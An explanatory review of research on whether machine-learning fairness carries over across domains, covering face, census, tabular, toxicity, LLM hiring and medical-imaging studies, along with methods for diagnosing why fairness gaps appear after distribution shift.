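Many medical datasets lack the demographic details that a fairness test needs. Census records list every respondent's sex and race, and paid annotators can add such labels to faces and comments. This makes it easier than in medicine to measure accuracy and fairness on the same unseen data, though researchers have not always measured both.

### Faces in four styles

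Lin and colleagues built Face4FairShifts because they considered earlier face datasets too weak a test of fairness in new domains. FairFace has 108,501 photographs of people from seven racial groups, and earlier researchers treated each group as a domain. The target domain then contains only one racial group, so researchers cannot compare racial groups within it. UTK-FairFace combines FairFace with a similar dataset, UTKFace, and treats each as a domain. Both consist of ordinary photographs, and a pretrained network's features differ much less between them than between the styles in Face4FairShifts.

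Face4FairShifts has 100,000 faces in four styles: photos, art, cartoons and sketches. At least three annotators labelled each face, and the majority vote set the label. The link between demographic group and other labels varies by style, so testing a model on a style left out of training changes both that link and the appearance of the images. This shift is somewhat artificial, though. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz's doubts about cartoon recognition apply here too, and a cartoon character has no race beyond what the annotators see in the drawing.

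In the joint test of accuracy and fairness, Lin and colleagues trained six fairness methods on three styles to tell whether a face is elderly, then tested them on the fourth. The table gives averages across the four styles, each held out in turn. FCR penalises inconsistent predictions across domains, and FVAE separates sensitive information from the other features.

| Method | Accuracy, sex test | Gap, men and women | Accuracy, race test | Gap, Black and other |
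|---|---|---|---|---|
| FEDORA | 82.22% | 0.132 | 74.53% | 0.146 |
| FLAIR | 82.25% | 0.148 | 74.22% | 0.151 |
| FATDM | 81.44% | 0.152 | 73.28% | 0.145 |
| FCR | 78.91% | 0.143 | 72.25% | 0.169 |
| EIIL | 76.13% | 0.152 | 69.13% | 0.153 |
| FVAE | 74.62% | 0.154 | 72.82% | 0.177 |

Each of these equalised odds gaps is the sum of the difference in true-positive rates and the difference in false-positive rates. FEDORA's gap of 0.132 therefore means that the larger difference is between 6.6 and 13.2 percentage points. FLAIR is just as accurate as FEDORA but has a larger gap between men and women.

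The benchmark doesn't report these models' gaps in familiar styles, so only a rough comparison is possible. On a random split, where all four styles appear in both training and test data, another fairness method, FNF, reached 79.3% accuracy with a gap of 0.070 between men and women. FEDORA was more accurate in unseen styles, but its gap was almost twice as large. FEDORA's gap in unseen domains was also larger on FairFace and UTK-FairFace, at 0.102 on both, compared with 0.060 and 0.030 for FNF on random splits. Some of the difference may come from the methods themselves. Pooling the styles also lets gaps in opposite directions cancel, which makes the random-split gaps look smaller.

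Lin and colleagues also ran general methods such as ERM, IRM and GroupDRO on the age task, and here accuracy is badly misleading. GroupDRO was 88.21% accurate but had an F1 score of 3.75 out of 100. In terms of true positives $TP$ and errors $E$, both as shares of all images, F1 is

$$F_1 = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + E}$$

With $E = 0.1179$ and $F_1 = 0.0375$, $TP$ is about 0.0023. Out of 10,000 faces, the model correctly picks out about 23 elderly ones and makes 1,179 mistakes. MMD had almost the same accuracy, 88.22%, and an F1 score of 46.32, which works out at about 508 elderly faces. (The published scores are averages over styles, so these counts are approximate.)

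By the same arithmetic, at most about 12% of the faces are elderly, so a model that called nobody elderly would be at least about 88% accurate and have no equalised odds gap. FEDORA's accuracy of 82.22% is lower than that, though the comparison may not hold if the joint test used a different balance of ages. The joint test also has no reported F1 scores, so it's hard to say how well any of the six models in the table recognise elderly people.

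Face4FairShifts reports no fairness scores for the general methods and no ERM baseline for the fairness methods, so it doesn't directly show whether a method that generalises better also preserves fairness. The images already have the necessary labels, so researchers could test this without collecting new data.

### Census records across states and years

In *Retiring Adult*, Ding, Hardt and colleagues (2021) wanted to replace the Adult Income dataset, which more than 300 fairness papers had used. Its task is to predict whether someone earned over $50,000 in 1994. In the dataset, 24% of people earned that much, but only 12% of Black people and 11% of women did. A plain logistic regression is 85% accurate overall and 92.7% accurate for women, largely because "no" is nearly always the right answer for them. When Ding and colleagues moved the income threshold, the fairness gaps changed a lot,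 and so did the accuracy lost in closing them. Results on Adult, including several described earlier, may therefore partly reflect the $50,000 threshold.

Their replacement draws on a much larger census survey and has five prediction tasks for each of the 50 states and Puerto Rico in each year from 2014 to 2018. On the income task, they trained gradient-boosted trees, a standard method for tabular data, and measured the demographic parity gap between White and Black people. They also tried two remedies. LFR (learning fair representations) transforms the inputs before training, and post-processing sets a separate acceptance threshold for each group after training. A developer can apply either to the whole country or state by state.

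| Model | Accuracy, national | Gap, national | Accuracy, by state | Gap, by state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No remedy | 81.7% | 17.7 | 82.8% | 16.9 |
| LFR | 78.7% | 16.6 | 79.4% | 14.0 |
| Separate thresholds | 79.2% | 0.3 | 80.2% | −0.6 |

The gaps are national figures, in percentage points. Training a separate model for each state gave higher accuracy in every row, probably because each model could fit local conditions. The effect of each remedy also varied by state. LFR cut the gap by about 10 points in some states and hardly at all in others, and separate thresholds lowered accuracy by less than 1 point in some states and nearly 5 in others.

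Ding and colleagues then trained a model in one state and tested it in the other 49. Accuracy and the demographic parity gap varied widely, and either could rise or fall. A model whose thresholds gave demographic parity in the training state could lose it in other states.

Separate thresholds can even make matters worse in a new state, as an invented example shows. Suppose scores in the home state are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and means of 0 for White people and −0.5 for Black people. Thresholds of 0.25 and −0.25 respectively accept 40.1% of each group. In another state, the mean for Black people is −0.2 and everything else is the same. The means now differ by only 0.2 but the thresholds still differ by 0.5, so they accept 40.1% of White people and 52.0% of Black people, a gap of 11.9 points. A single threshold of 0.25 would have left a gap of 7.5 points in the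 other direction.

Moving a model to a later year did much less harm than moving it to another place. When Ding and colleagues trained on national data from 2014 and tested on each year to 2018, accuracy fell slightly while the demographic parity gap stayed essentially constant, with or without a fairness remedy. They do not settle why, but incomes may have risen past the fixed $50,000 threshold while people's jobs, schooling and hours changed little. The model would then keep making the same predictions for each group, which preserves demographic parity by Singh and colleagues' first condition, even as more of the predictions became wrong. Changes within states may also cancel out in the national results.

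In *A Comprehensive View of Fairness through Distributional Stability*, ERM's equalised odds gap varied little with the demographic make-up of the held-out state, but states also differ in the jobs and incomes of people in each group.

### Accuracy on fifteen tabular tasks

Gardner, Popović and Schmidt (2023), in *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift*, compared 19 methods on 15 yes-or-no tasks using data from surveys, hospitals, schools and lenders. They tried up to 100 settings for each method and selected models using source data. The table shows how much a well-tuned tree model's accuracy drops from source to target on six of the tasks.

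| Task | What separates the domains | Drop, points |
|---|---|---|
| Next answer in a school exercise | School | 34.5 |
| Public health insurance | Disability status | 14.5 |
| Lead in children's blood | Poverty level | 5.1 |
| Diabetes | Race | 4.5 |
| Food stamps | Region | 2.4 |
| Income | Region | 1.3 |

No method consistently beat ordinary tree models. The robust and domain generalisation methods tended to shrink the drop in accuracy from source to target, but by lowering source accuracy rather than raising target accuracy. This resembles levelling down between groups, so a smaller drop is not in itself an improvement.

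Across all tasks and methods, source and target accuracy had a correlation of 0.81. Part of that correlation must come from pooling tasks, since an easy task tends to be easy in both environments. The size of the drop in accuracy from source to target had a correlation of about 0.7 with the change in the label's base rate. This change also matters for fairness, because demographic parity gaps depend on base rates.

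Gardner and colleagues measure accuracy, not group fairness. But in tasks where the domains are social groups, such as diabetes and disability, the drop in accuracy is a gap between people the model was trained on and people it wasn't. Some of that gap may arise because the second group is harder to predict, as with the wheat photos in WILDS. For the income task, the average drop in accuracy across regions is only about a point. That figure alone would give a developer little reason to suspect the changes in demographic parity that Ding and colleagues found between states.

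### Shifted splits in place of random ones

Most fairness papers test on a random split of one dataset. In *Preserving Fairness in AI under Domain Shift*, Stan and Rostami (2023) repeated such tests but deliberately put different kinds of people in the source and target data. In one split of the Adult dataset, the source contains White people with more than 12 years of education and the target contains non-White people with less than 12. This is another compound shift, because the share with a high income also falls, from 47% to 9%.

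The table gives the equal opportunity gap between men and women, in percentage points, averaged over seven runs. The column headings name the characteristics that differ between source and target.

| Method | Random split | Race, education | Race, age | Age, education |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fairness method | 30 | 53 | 25 | 92 |
| Adversarial debiasing | 13 | 33 | 25 | 15 |
| Reject option classification | 1 | 25 | 20 | 0 |
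| Exponentiated gradient reduction | 2 | 16 | 19 | 40 |
| Stan and Rostami's method | 7 | 5 | 19 | 6 |

Exponentiated gradient reduction, which reweights the training data to meet a fairness constraint, looks almost perfectly fair on the random split, but its gap is at least eight times as large on every shifted split. Its demographic parity gap, however, was 6 points on the random split and 6 and 2 points on the first two shifted splits, so an auditor who checked only demographic parity would not have noticed a problem on those two.

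The zero for reject option classification, a method that changes uncertain predictions in favour of the disadvantaged group, does not show that the method worked, because its balanced accuracy on that split was 50%, the same as guessing. The last two columns also rest on very few people. Based on the published shares, the "age, education" target has about 15 women with a high income, and the "race, age" target has about 20. The "race, education" target has almost 90, so it is the best evidence of the three. Even there, some of the gap may have existed in the new source population, because the random and shifted tests use models trained on different people.

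Stan and Rostami propose a method that uses an adversary to remove information about sex from the features and aligns the source and target features. It uses unlabelled target records, including each person's sex, so it is domain adaptation rather than domain generalisation. They also selected models partly by demographic parity in the target. On the smallest test, with 50 target records from COMPAS, the method failed completely, giving a positive prediction to every member of one sex and to no member of the other.

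### Toxic comments with the association reversed

Adragna, Creager and colleagues (2020), in *Fairness and Robustness in Invariant Learning*, asked whether a domain generalisation method makes a text classifier fairer in a new environment. They used the same CivilComments data as WILDS but built their own unseen environment. In every environment, half of the comments are toxic and half concern a chosen identity, such as Black people. In the two training environments, 80% and 90% of comments are either both toxic and about the identity or neither. In the unseen environment, only 10% are. This is the Colored MNIST design with identity in place of colour, and a pure example of correlation shift.

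They trained a logistic regression with either ERM or IRM on sentence embeddings (lists of numbers that represent a comment's meaning). The table gives results in the target, averaged over ten runs. The equalised odds gap here is the average of the gaps in the two error rates, in percentage points.

| Identity | ERM accuracy | IRM accuracy | ERM gap | IRM gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 48.2% | 58.1% | 49.6 | 29.8 |
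| Muslim | 48.6% | 57.0% | 48.8 | 32.5 |
| LGBTQ | 55.7% | 60.5% | 38.2 | 23.6 |
| Neurodiverse | 63.0% | 62.5% | 26.9 | 25.0 |

For the first three identities, IRM was fairer than ERM and more accurate in the target, but 4 to 6 points less accurate in the source. When Adragna and colleagues gave the models the identity label as an extra input, ERM lost about 12 more points in the target on average and IRM about 3 more, so IRM seems to rely less on identity.

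This success is modest. Guessing would be right half the time, and Adragna and colleagues estimate that a model that ignored the misleading association could reach 80%. Gaps of 24 to 33 points are also far too large for a real moderation system.

The feature IRM learned was probably comment length. IRM scored 62.3% with embeddings that sum the word vectors, and so grow with length, but 50.0% in both source and target with embeddings that average them. Length was equally useful in all three environments, but it doesn't make a comment toxic, and it would be a poor guide on a site that limits post length.

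Zhang and colleagues found no clear gain of this kind in their medical benchmark. Model selection may explain part of the difference, because Adragna and colleagues chose hyperparameters partly by accuracy in the reversed environment. IRM's advantage on Colored MNIST depended on similar access to target data. The result from Adragna and colleagues suggests that IRM can produce a fairer model under this shift, but it does not show that a developer without target data would find that model.

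### Language models in a new prompt

Companies that use a general language model seldom train it on their own data. They write a prompt instead, so a new environment is a new prompt or task. The question is whether a bias test in one setting predicts the model's behaviour in another.

Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, studied this in hiring by giving models real résumés, changing only the name to suggest a Black or White, male or female candidate, and asking whether to offer an interview. Every prompt included one of four instructions against discrimination, and the results below are averages over all four. In the simple setting, which followed earlier studies, four open models had gaps in interview rates of less than 2 percentage points.

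Karvonen and Marks then added the company's name, its location and a description of its culture from its public careers page, as a real employer might. With details from Meta, the gap for Mistral Small 24B rose from 2 to 11 points, and gaps of 6 to 9 points appeared for GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash. All these gaps favoured Black candidates over White ones, and women had a similar, usually smaller, advantage over men. Removing the phrases about diversity from Meta's description made little difference.

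The gaps were also hard to predict. In the three commercial models, an instruction to reason before answering removed them, and a further instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates brought them back. Claude 4 Sonnet rejected almost everybody under the 10% rule, which would have hidden any gap, so an older version replaced it. In one test, the decision on 63 résumés changed with the candidate's apparent race or sex, but the written reasons never mentioned either.

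Their remedy edits the network's internal activations instead of the prompt. From a separate set of invented scenarios, they computed the average activations for each group and took the difference as a direction $u$, scaled to length 1. If $b$ is the midpoint between the groups along that direction, the edit replaces each activation $v$ with

$$v' = v - (\langle v, u\rangle - b)\,u$$

Every candidate then has the same value, $b$, along $u$. The edit brought gaps in the open models below 2.5 points in every setting, and usually below 1. It also worked when the résumé had no name but mentioned an alumni group from a historically Black college. Scores on a test of general knowledge fell by 0.1 to 3.7 percentage points.

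These prompts still lacked a detailed job description, and the models are more than a year old, so the gaps may be larger or smaller in current models. There is stronger evidence that a near-zero gap in a simple test can become large in a realistic one, since this happened in models from several developers.

*Bias after Prompting* (Sivakumar, Mackraz and colleagues, 2025) found more continuity between the biases of pretrained models and their biases after prompting for a task. The correlation was at least 0.94 for gender when models had to work out whom a pronoun refers to. In question answering, it was at least 0.98 for age and at least 0.69 for religion. None of the anti-bias prompts tested worked consistently.

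Both results can hold, because a high correlation means that the same biases remain relatively large or small, even if all of them grow. Sivakumar and colleagues' finding suggests that prompts leave much of a model's underlying bias in place, which would help explain why the bias reappeared when the hiring prompt changed.

Some of the disagreement between settings is measurement error. *BiAxisBias* (2026) compares ways of allocating 200 responses per model, using results from 360 prompt templates as the reference. Using a single template gave an average error of 10.63 points, and drawing at random from all the templates reduced it to 1.86. An error of that size is as large as the gap in Mistral. Collecting more answers to one prompt can't show how much the result depends on the prompt. *Measuring Bias or Measuring the Task* (2025) similarly reports that mentioning gender in the prompt, or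 adding task instructions, significantly changed which pronouns the models used.

Greater accuracy doesn't reliably make language models fairer either. In *LLMs on Trial* (2025), a comparison of 13 models on criminal sentencing, the more accurate models were also more biased, perhaps because they had learned the patterns in real judgments. The defendant's wealth significantly affected the sentence in 10 of the 13. Models that gave less consistent answers had fewer detectable biases, but randomness may have hidden some of theirs. *HALF* (2025), which tests models in several areas of use, also concludes that accuracy on neutral questions doesn't predict fairness when demographic details vary.

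### Faces, records and text compared

The state-to-state census test and the hiring test are the most informative, because they test the same model in more than one setting. In both, a model could have almost no fairness gap where its developer had checked and a substantial one elsewhere. The face benchmark and the toxicity experiment compare methods within the target environment, so they show which models are fairer there but not whether fairness carried over. In the national census data, fairness still held after four years, which suggests that the kind of change matters more than whether there is a change.

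Corrections fitted to one setting worked poorly in others. Group-specific thresholds failed in other states, and instructions against bias failed in longer prompts. Removing demographic information from inside the network worked much better for hiring, as it did across hospitals in Yang and colleagues' experiments. *Let's Unlearn Stereotypes Before Decision-Making* (2025) similarly reports that removing gender associations from language models could make their later decisions fairer, although the benefit depended on the model and how it was used.

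The census records give reason for caution about that remedy. Adversarial debiasing also tries to suppress information about sex, but its gap still grew from 13 to 33 points in Stan and Rostami's best-supported test. The hiring test is easier because the résumés in each pair differ only in the sign of race or sex, so hiding that sign removes any basis for treating them differently. In census and hospital data, men and women also differ in the model's other inputs and in how often the outcome occurs, so a model that can't distinguish the sexes may still make more mistakes for one of them.

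## Finding out why fairness failed to carry over

Group-specific thresholds failed in new states because they corrected for score differences that existed only in the original state. A hospital that finds a new fairness gap can make the same mistake if it chooses a fix before it knows what changed. Schrouff and colleagues developed a procedure for identifying what changed and tried it on two medical models whose fairness had not carried over.

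### Testing each part of the data

1. Draw a causal graph of the sensitive attribute $A$, the inputs $X$ and the label $Y$, with an arrow from each cause to its effect. In diagnosis, the illness usually causes what the image shows, so the arrow runs from $Y$ to $X$. Age may affect both.
2. Add an environment variable $S$, which is 0 in the source and 1 in the target.
3. For each variable $U$, reweight the patients so that its direct causes, called its parents or $\mathrm{pa}(U)$, have the same distribution in both environments.
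4. Test whether the weighted averages of $U$ still differ. If they do, the environment affects $U$ directly, so draw an arrow from $S$ to $U$.

Without step 3, a hospital with older patients might seem to have a different disease pattern when only the ages differ. The weight of a patient with parent values $v$ in environment $s$ is

$$w_s(v) \propto \frac{1}{P(\mathrm{pa}(U)=v \mid S=s)}$$

so every combination of parent values counts equally. Here is an invented example with 1,000 patients per hospital, where age is the only parent of illness.

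| Hospital | Young patients (ill) | Old patients (ill) | Ill, unweighted | Ill, reweighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source | 800 (80) | 200 (60) | 14% | 20% |
| Target B | 400 (40) | 600 (180) | 22% | 20% |
| Target C | 400 (40) | 600 (300) | 34% | 30% |
| Target D | 400 (80) | 600 (120) | 20% | 20% |

In the source, a young patient has weight $1/0.8 = 1.25$ and an old one $1/0.2 = 5$. The reweighted share of ill patients is

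$$\frac{80 \times 1.25 + 60 \times 5}{800 \times 1.25 + 200 \times 5} = \frac{400}{2000} = 20\%$$

Target B has more illness than the source only because its patients are older, and the difference disappears after reweighting. In target C, a 10-point difference remains, so the graph needs an arrow from $S$ to $Y$.

The test can fail, as it does for target D. Compared with the source, illness in target D is twice as common among the young and a third less common among the old, but the two changes cancel in the weighted average. Such changes could create a gap between age groups, so it would be wise to compare the rates within each group as well.

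The parent variables take many values in real patients, so Schrouff and colleagues train a classifier to distinguish source patients from target patients and compute the weights from its probabilities. For images, they compare the outputs of a model that predicts the label, so they miss any change in the images that doesn't affect those outputs.

They checked the procedure by comparing US skin data with itself, where a test at the 5% level should raise a false alarm 5% of the time. For the labels, the false alarm rate was between 2% and 8.5%. When they removed some of the younger acne patients, the tests correctly found changes in age and labels but none in the images. However, they repeat each test on many random resamples and then test whether the resulting statistics average zero. This may make the P values too small, as with the bootstrap draws in Yang and colleagues' comparisons, so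 borderline results deserve little weight.

### Skin conditions in Colombia

The first model sorts photographs of skin into 26 named conditions and an "other" category. Schrouff and colleagues trained it on cases from a US teledermatology service and tested it on 1,843 cases from Colombia. The table gives the percentage of cases in which the right condition was among the model's top three.

| Age | United States | Colombia | Fall in points |
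|---|---|---|---|
| 18–29 | 88.51 | 81.85 | 6.66 |
| 30–44 | 88.38 | 80.21 | 8.17 |
| 45–64 | 88.89 | 74.68 | 14.21 |
| 65–89 | 87.84 | 68.98 | 18.86 |

The largest gap between age groups grew from 1.05 to 12.86 points. Overall accuracy fell from 88.5% on the US data to 79.4% on the Colombian data. The US data had only adults, but the Colombian data included 544 children, for whom the model was right 85% of the time. For Colombian adults alone, accuracy works out at about 77%.

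The tests found a compound shift, with arrows from $S$ to all three variables:

- *Age.* The median was 40 in the US data and 44 in the Colombian data. The mix of sexes was similar.
- *Labels.* After reweighting for age and sex, 3 of the 27 categories differed in frequency. Among women over 65, for example, eczema was more common in the US data.
- *Images.* A difference remained after reweighting for the condition as well. Older women with one type of harmless growth had a median of three photographs per case in the US and five in Colombia.

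So none of the invariance conditions for fairness holds. The tests don't show how much each change contributed to the gap, but different disease rates are unlikely to fully explain it. For the same type of growth, accuracy rose with age in Colombia but not in the US, although these groups were small.

Schrouff and colleagues also tested the model on 21,661 cases from skin cancer clinics in Australia and New Zealand, where the age gap was 21 points. This time 25 of the 27 categories differed. Cancer clinics see different patients, but smaller differences are also easier to detect in a sample almost twelve times as large. The 24 categories that passed the test in Colombia may have had too few cases to show a difference.

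### From general to cardiac intensive care

The second model uses the first 24 hours of records to predict whether a patient will stay in intensive care for more than three days. Schrouff and colleagues trained it on 80% of the 17,641 patients in a Boston hospital's general units and tested it on 10,442 patients in its cardiac units. Overall accuracy rose from 78.6% to 79.7%, while the gap between the sexes grew from about 1 point to 2.7.

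The largest accuracy gap between age groups stayed at about 7 points, but accuracy changed unevenly across the groups. It rose from 78.8% to 83.2% for patients aged 45 to 64, but only from 76.6% to 77.2% for those over 65. An auditor who compared only the largest gap would have missed this difference.

The graph for this task also includes earlier illnesses and treatments. Schrouff and colleagues found that the type of unit affected age and sex, 5 of 30 earlier illnesses, and treatments, but found no significant effect on laboratory results and vital signs ($p = 0.45$) or length of stay ($p = 0.18$). They suspect that the reason for admission, which the data do not record, drives most of the differences.

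The two non-significant results are weak evidence that nothing changed. A classifier could tell the two kinds of unit apart with 87% accuracy from demographics, earlier illnesses and treatments, so few patients had a close match in the other environment. Those few receive large weights and dominate the average. A common estimate of the effective sample size is

$$n_{\mathrm{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

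With 950 patients at weight 1 and 50 at weight 10, the 1,000 patients provide about as much information as 353 equally weighted ones.

A wrong graph can also lead to the wrong explanation for the failure. If the developer leaves out the arrow from age to illness, or the hospital never recorded age, target B in the invented example appears to have a new disease pattern. The tests cannot show which differences are unfair. *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases* (2025) proposes that an expert mark each causal pathway in the graph as fair or unfair. It then defines the fairest model as the one that performs best on data, real or hypothetical, without the unfair pathways.

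### A correction that worked only on the source

Schrouff and colleagues tried to close the intensive care model's age gap by adjusting its predictions to satisfy equalised odds in the general units.

| Gap between age groups, points | General units | Cardiac units |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, before correction | 7 | 7 |
| Accuracy, after correction | 0.8 | 11.4 |
| Equalised odds, before correction | 5 | 5 |
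| Equalised odds, after correction | almost 0 | 16 |

The correction made the model less fair in the cardiac units, probably because it compensated for an age pattern that those units didn't have. A similar correction for demographic parity also removed the gap in the general units. In the cardiac units, the gap went from 6.6 to 7.8 points, a change within the variation between training runs.

More varied training data didn't solve the problem in dermatology either. Adding the Australian cases roughly doubled the training set, but the age gap in Colombia was still 11.4 points when only the model's first choice counted, compared with 11.5 for the original model. The added data also introduced new differences between the training set and the Colombian data, since cancers were now more common in training than in Colombia.

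### Matching the remedy to the change

A correction made on source data carries over reliably only in special cases, mainly when the group proportions have changed and nothing else has. The table draws on Schrouff and colleagues' review of remedies.

| What changed | Reasonable response | Data needed from the target |
|---|---|---|
| Only group proportions | Close the gap on source data | Enough to check that nothing else changed |
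| Only how common the illness is in each group | Leave equalised odds alone, and correct each group's probabilities | Unlabelled records that include the group |
| Only the inputs, for example because of a new scanner | Make the images or features match the source within each group | Unlabelled images, and preferably some labelled cases |
| Several of these | Measure the gap locally, retrain if necessary and measure again, or don't deploy | Labelled patients from every group |

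The last row is probably the usual case for hospitals. Yang and colleagues found statistically significant shifts in labels, images and group-specific distributions across their X-ray collections, although with samples that large, even small differences are significant. Choosing only inputs that satisfy the invariance conditions does not solve the problem, because it leaves the intensive care model with no inputs.

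Schrouff and colleagues recommend collecting data early from the places where a model may be used, and running it there first without letting it influence care. During this trial, the hospital can also collect labels and measure the gap. It should not deploy the model if it can't label enough patients in the groups most at risk, or if the gap remains too large after retraining. It could also choose a task where errors do less harm.

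When only the illness rates have changed, unlabelled records can be enough. *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift* estimates the new rate in each group from the model's own predictions. One way to do this follows from the share of the group that the model flags, $q$:

$$q = \pi\,\mathrm{TPR} + (1-\pi)\,\mathrm{FPR} \quad\Rightarrow\quad \pi = \frac{q - \mathrm{FPR}}{\mathrm{TPR} - \mathrm{FPR}}$$

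Here $\pi$ is the share who are ill, and TPR and FPR are the true-positive and false-positive rates from the source. If the model detects 90% of ill women, wrongly flags 10% of healthy women and now flags 26% of all women, then 20% of all women are ill. The hospital can then correct the probabilities and, if it must equalise positive rates, set new thresholds. On census records with artificially shifted base rates, this reduced the demographic parity gap from 18.9 to 1.3 points but lowered accuracy from 84.6% to 82.1%. In a synthetic test, however, the equalised odds gap rose from about 3 to 15 points, so the method suits only a hospital that has chosen demographic parity.

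The estimate is wrong if something else has changed too. Suppose a new scanner doubles the false-positive rate to 20%. The model then flags 34% of women, and the formula gives an illness rate of 30% although the true rate is still 20%. The correction would raise women's risk scores, which the scanner has already made too high.

*Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI* (Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues, 2024) presents a method designed to identify, without labels, whether illness rates have changed, the images have changed, or both. It compares new images with reference images using the diagnostic model's outputs and general features from a network trained without labels. If either differs, it estimates the new illness rate, resamples the reference images to match, and compares again. If the features no longer differ, it attributes the shift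 to illness rates alone. If they still differ, it concludes that the images have changed and checks the outputs again to determine whether illness rates changed too.

With 500 new images, the method correctly identified 85% of changes in illness rates and 89% of changes in scanner or image source. With 1,000 images, it identified 85% of combined changes. Roschewitz and colleagues created these changes by resampling existing collections, so the method may do worse on images from new hospitals. It can't distinguish a new scanner from a new mix of patients. It also examines all patients together, so to diagnose a fairness gap, a hospital would have to run it separately for each group, with perhaps 500 images from each.

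### How much each change contributed

If the tests find several changes, a hospital will want to know which to fix first. *Causal Attribution of Model Performance Gaps in Medical Imaging Under Distribution Shifts* (Gordaliza, Molchanova and colleagues, 2025) uses Shapley values to divide a fall in performance among its causes. The method credits each change with its average effect over every order in which the changes could have happened.

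The same calculation works for a signed fairness gap. Suppose the gap is 2 points in the source and 13 in the target. With only the target's images it would be 8, and with only the target's labelling practice it would be 4. The contributions are

$$\text{images: } \tfrac{1}{2}\big[(8-2)+(13-4)\big] = 7.5, \qquad \text{labelling: } \tfrac{1}{2}\big[(4-2)+(13-8)\big] = 3.5$$

which add up to the 11-point increase. Nobody observes the two intermediate gaps, so the developer has to estimate them by reweighting, with the same risk of extreme weights as in Schrouff and colleagues' tests.

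Gordaliza and colleagues applied the method to the average performance, not a fairness gap, of a model that outlines multiple sclerosis lesions on brain scans. When the test scans came from a new centre, changes in the images accounted for 6.5 points of the fall in overlap with the expert's outline, and changes in annotation for 2.6. When the annotator changed instead, annotation accounted for 7.4 points and images for 1.6. The ranking of causes is tentative because the standard deviations were between 5.8 and 9.1 points and the study had only 53 patients. The method also needs a known causal graph.

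Singh, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Who experiences large model decay and why?*, avoid the need for a detailed graph. Their method, SHIFT, searches for any sufficiently large subgroup in which the model has become much worse. Let $Z_d(x)$ be the expected loss for a person with inputs $x$ in environment $d$, where 0 is the source and 1 the target. The change in loss for subgroup $G$ then has two parts:

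$$\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_1[Z_0 \mid G] - \mathbb{E}_0[Z_0 \mid G]}_{\text{different inputs}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_1[Z_1 - Z_0 \mid G]}_{\text{different outcomes for the same inputs}}$$

One could divide the change in a gap between women and men in the same way, by calculating both parts for each group and subtracting one group's results from the other's. If either part is too large in some subgroup, a second stage of SHIFT searches for a few variables that could explain it.

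In one test, a model that predicts readmission moved from an academic hospital to one that serves mainly poorer patients. Accuracy fell by 6.1% on average, but by 15.4% in a subgroup that made up 42% of the new patients. SHIFT flagged the number of emergency visits, and Singh, Xia and colleagues found that the two hospitals had extracted this number from their records differently. Once they corrected it, the test for different inputs no longer found a significant problem. No fairness constraint would have fixed this data error. Because data processing can cause such failures, *Tracing Distribution Shifts with Causal System Maps* (2025) includes it in the causal graph, so that a failed computing job appears as a possible cause alongside changes in the population.

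SHIFT needs labelled target data. With few patients, its first stage may miss a harmed subgroup, and its second may list many irrelevant variables because it keeps every explanation that the data can't rule out.

Differences between the groups themselves may also explain a gap. To check this, Pfohl and colleagues reweight the whole population so that its inputs match, for example, those of Black patients, then compare the model's performance on it with its performance on Black patients. If the two are equal, the difference in inputs explains the gap. In US census data, differences in inputs explained much of the racial gap in performance when predicting income, but generally not when predicting public health insurance. Running the check in both the source and target environments would show whether the explanation has changed. A poor model can also pass the check, so a better model might still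 reduce a gap that the inputs explain.

### Retraining, and gaps that move over time

Local retraining can widen a gap between groups if the developer watches only overall performance. In *Emerging algorithmic bias*, Davis, Dorn and colleagues (2025) followed models of three surgical complications through 1.7 million operations on US veterans. They trained the models on data from 2013 and measured gaps by race and sex every quarter until 2023. In a second version of the models, an automatic monitor adjusted a model whenever its overall calibration worsened. While gaps were changing, these updates closed some and widened others.

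This is unsurprising, because the updates were recalibrations that applied one correction to everybody. The simpler corrections move all scores up or down without changing the order of patients, so they affect error rates much as a new threshold would. SHIFT supports a more targeted approach. When a health insurance model was moved from Nebraska to Louisiana, retraining it for everyone raised the AUROC from 0.692 to 0.730. Updating it only for the harmed subgroup, using only the variables that SHIFT had flagged, raised the AUROC to 0.748. The intervals for the two updates overlap, but retraining for everyone made the model worse for some people, which the targeted update largely avoided.

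A gap can also change while the model's outputs stay fixed. In *Fairness Drift*, Liu (2026) studied property assessments in Cook County, Illinois, which determine each owner's tax. The county had long assessed cheap homes too high relative to their sale prices. In the southern suburbs in 2017, the ratio of assessment to sale price was about 4% lower for a home that sold for 10% more. Over the next five years, prices nearly doubled in the cheapest fifth of neighbourhoods and rose by about a quarter in the most expensive fifth. The faster growth in cheap neighbourhoods had already removed almost a fifth of the disparity before the county's next reassessment.

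When the county introduced a machine-learning system there in 2023, the disparity did not measurably change. The same system had removed about half of the disparity in Chicago in 2021, though the statistical evidence for that figure is moderate. Liu separated the system's effect from the market's by comparing each area with others that the new system had not yet reached, because a simple before-and-after comparison would have mixed the two. Liu recommends auditing fairness whenever prices in different parts of the market start to move apart, as well as on fixed dates.
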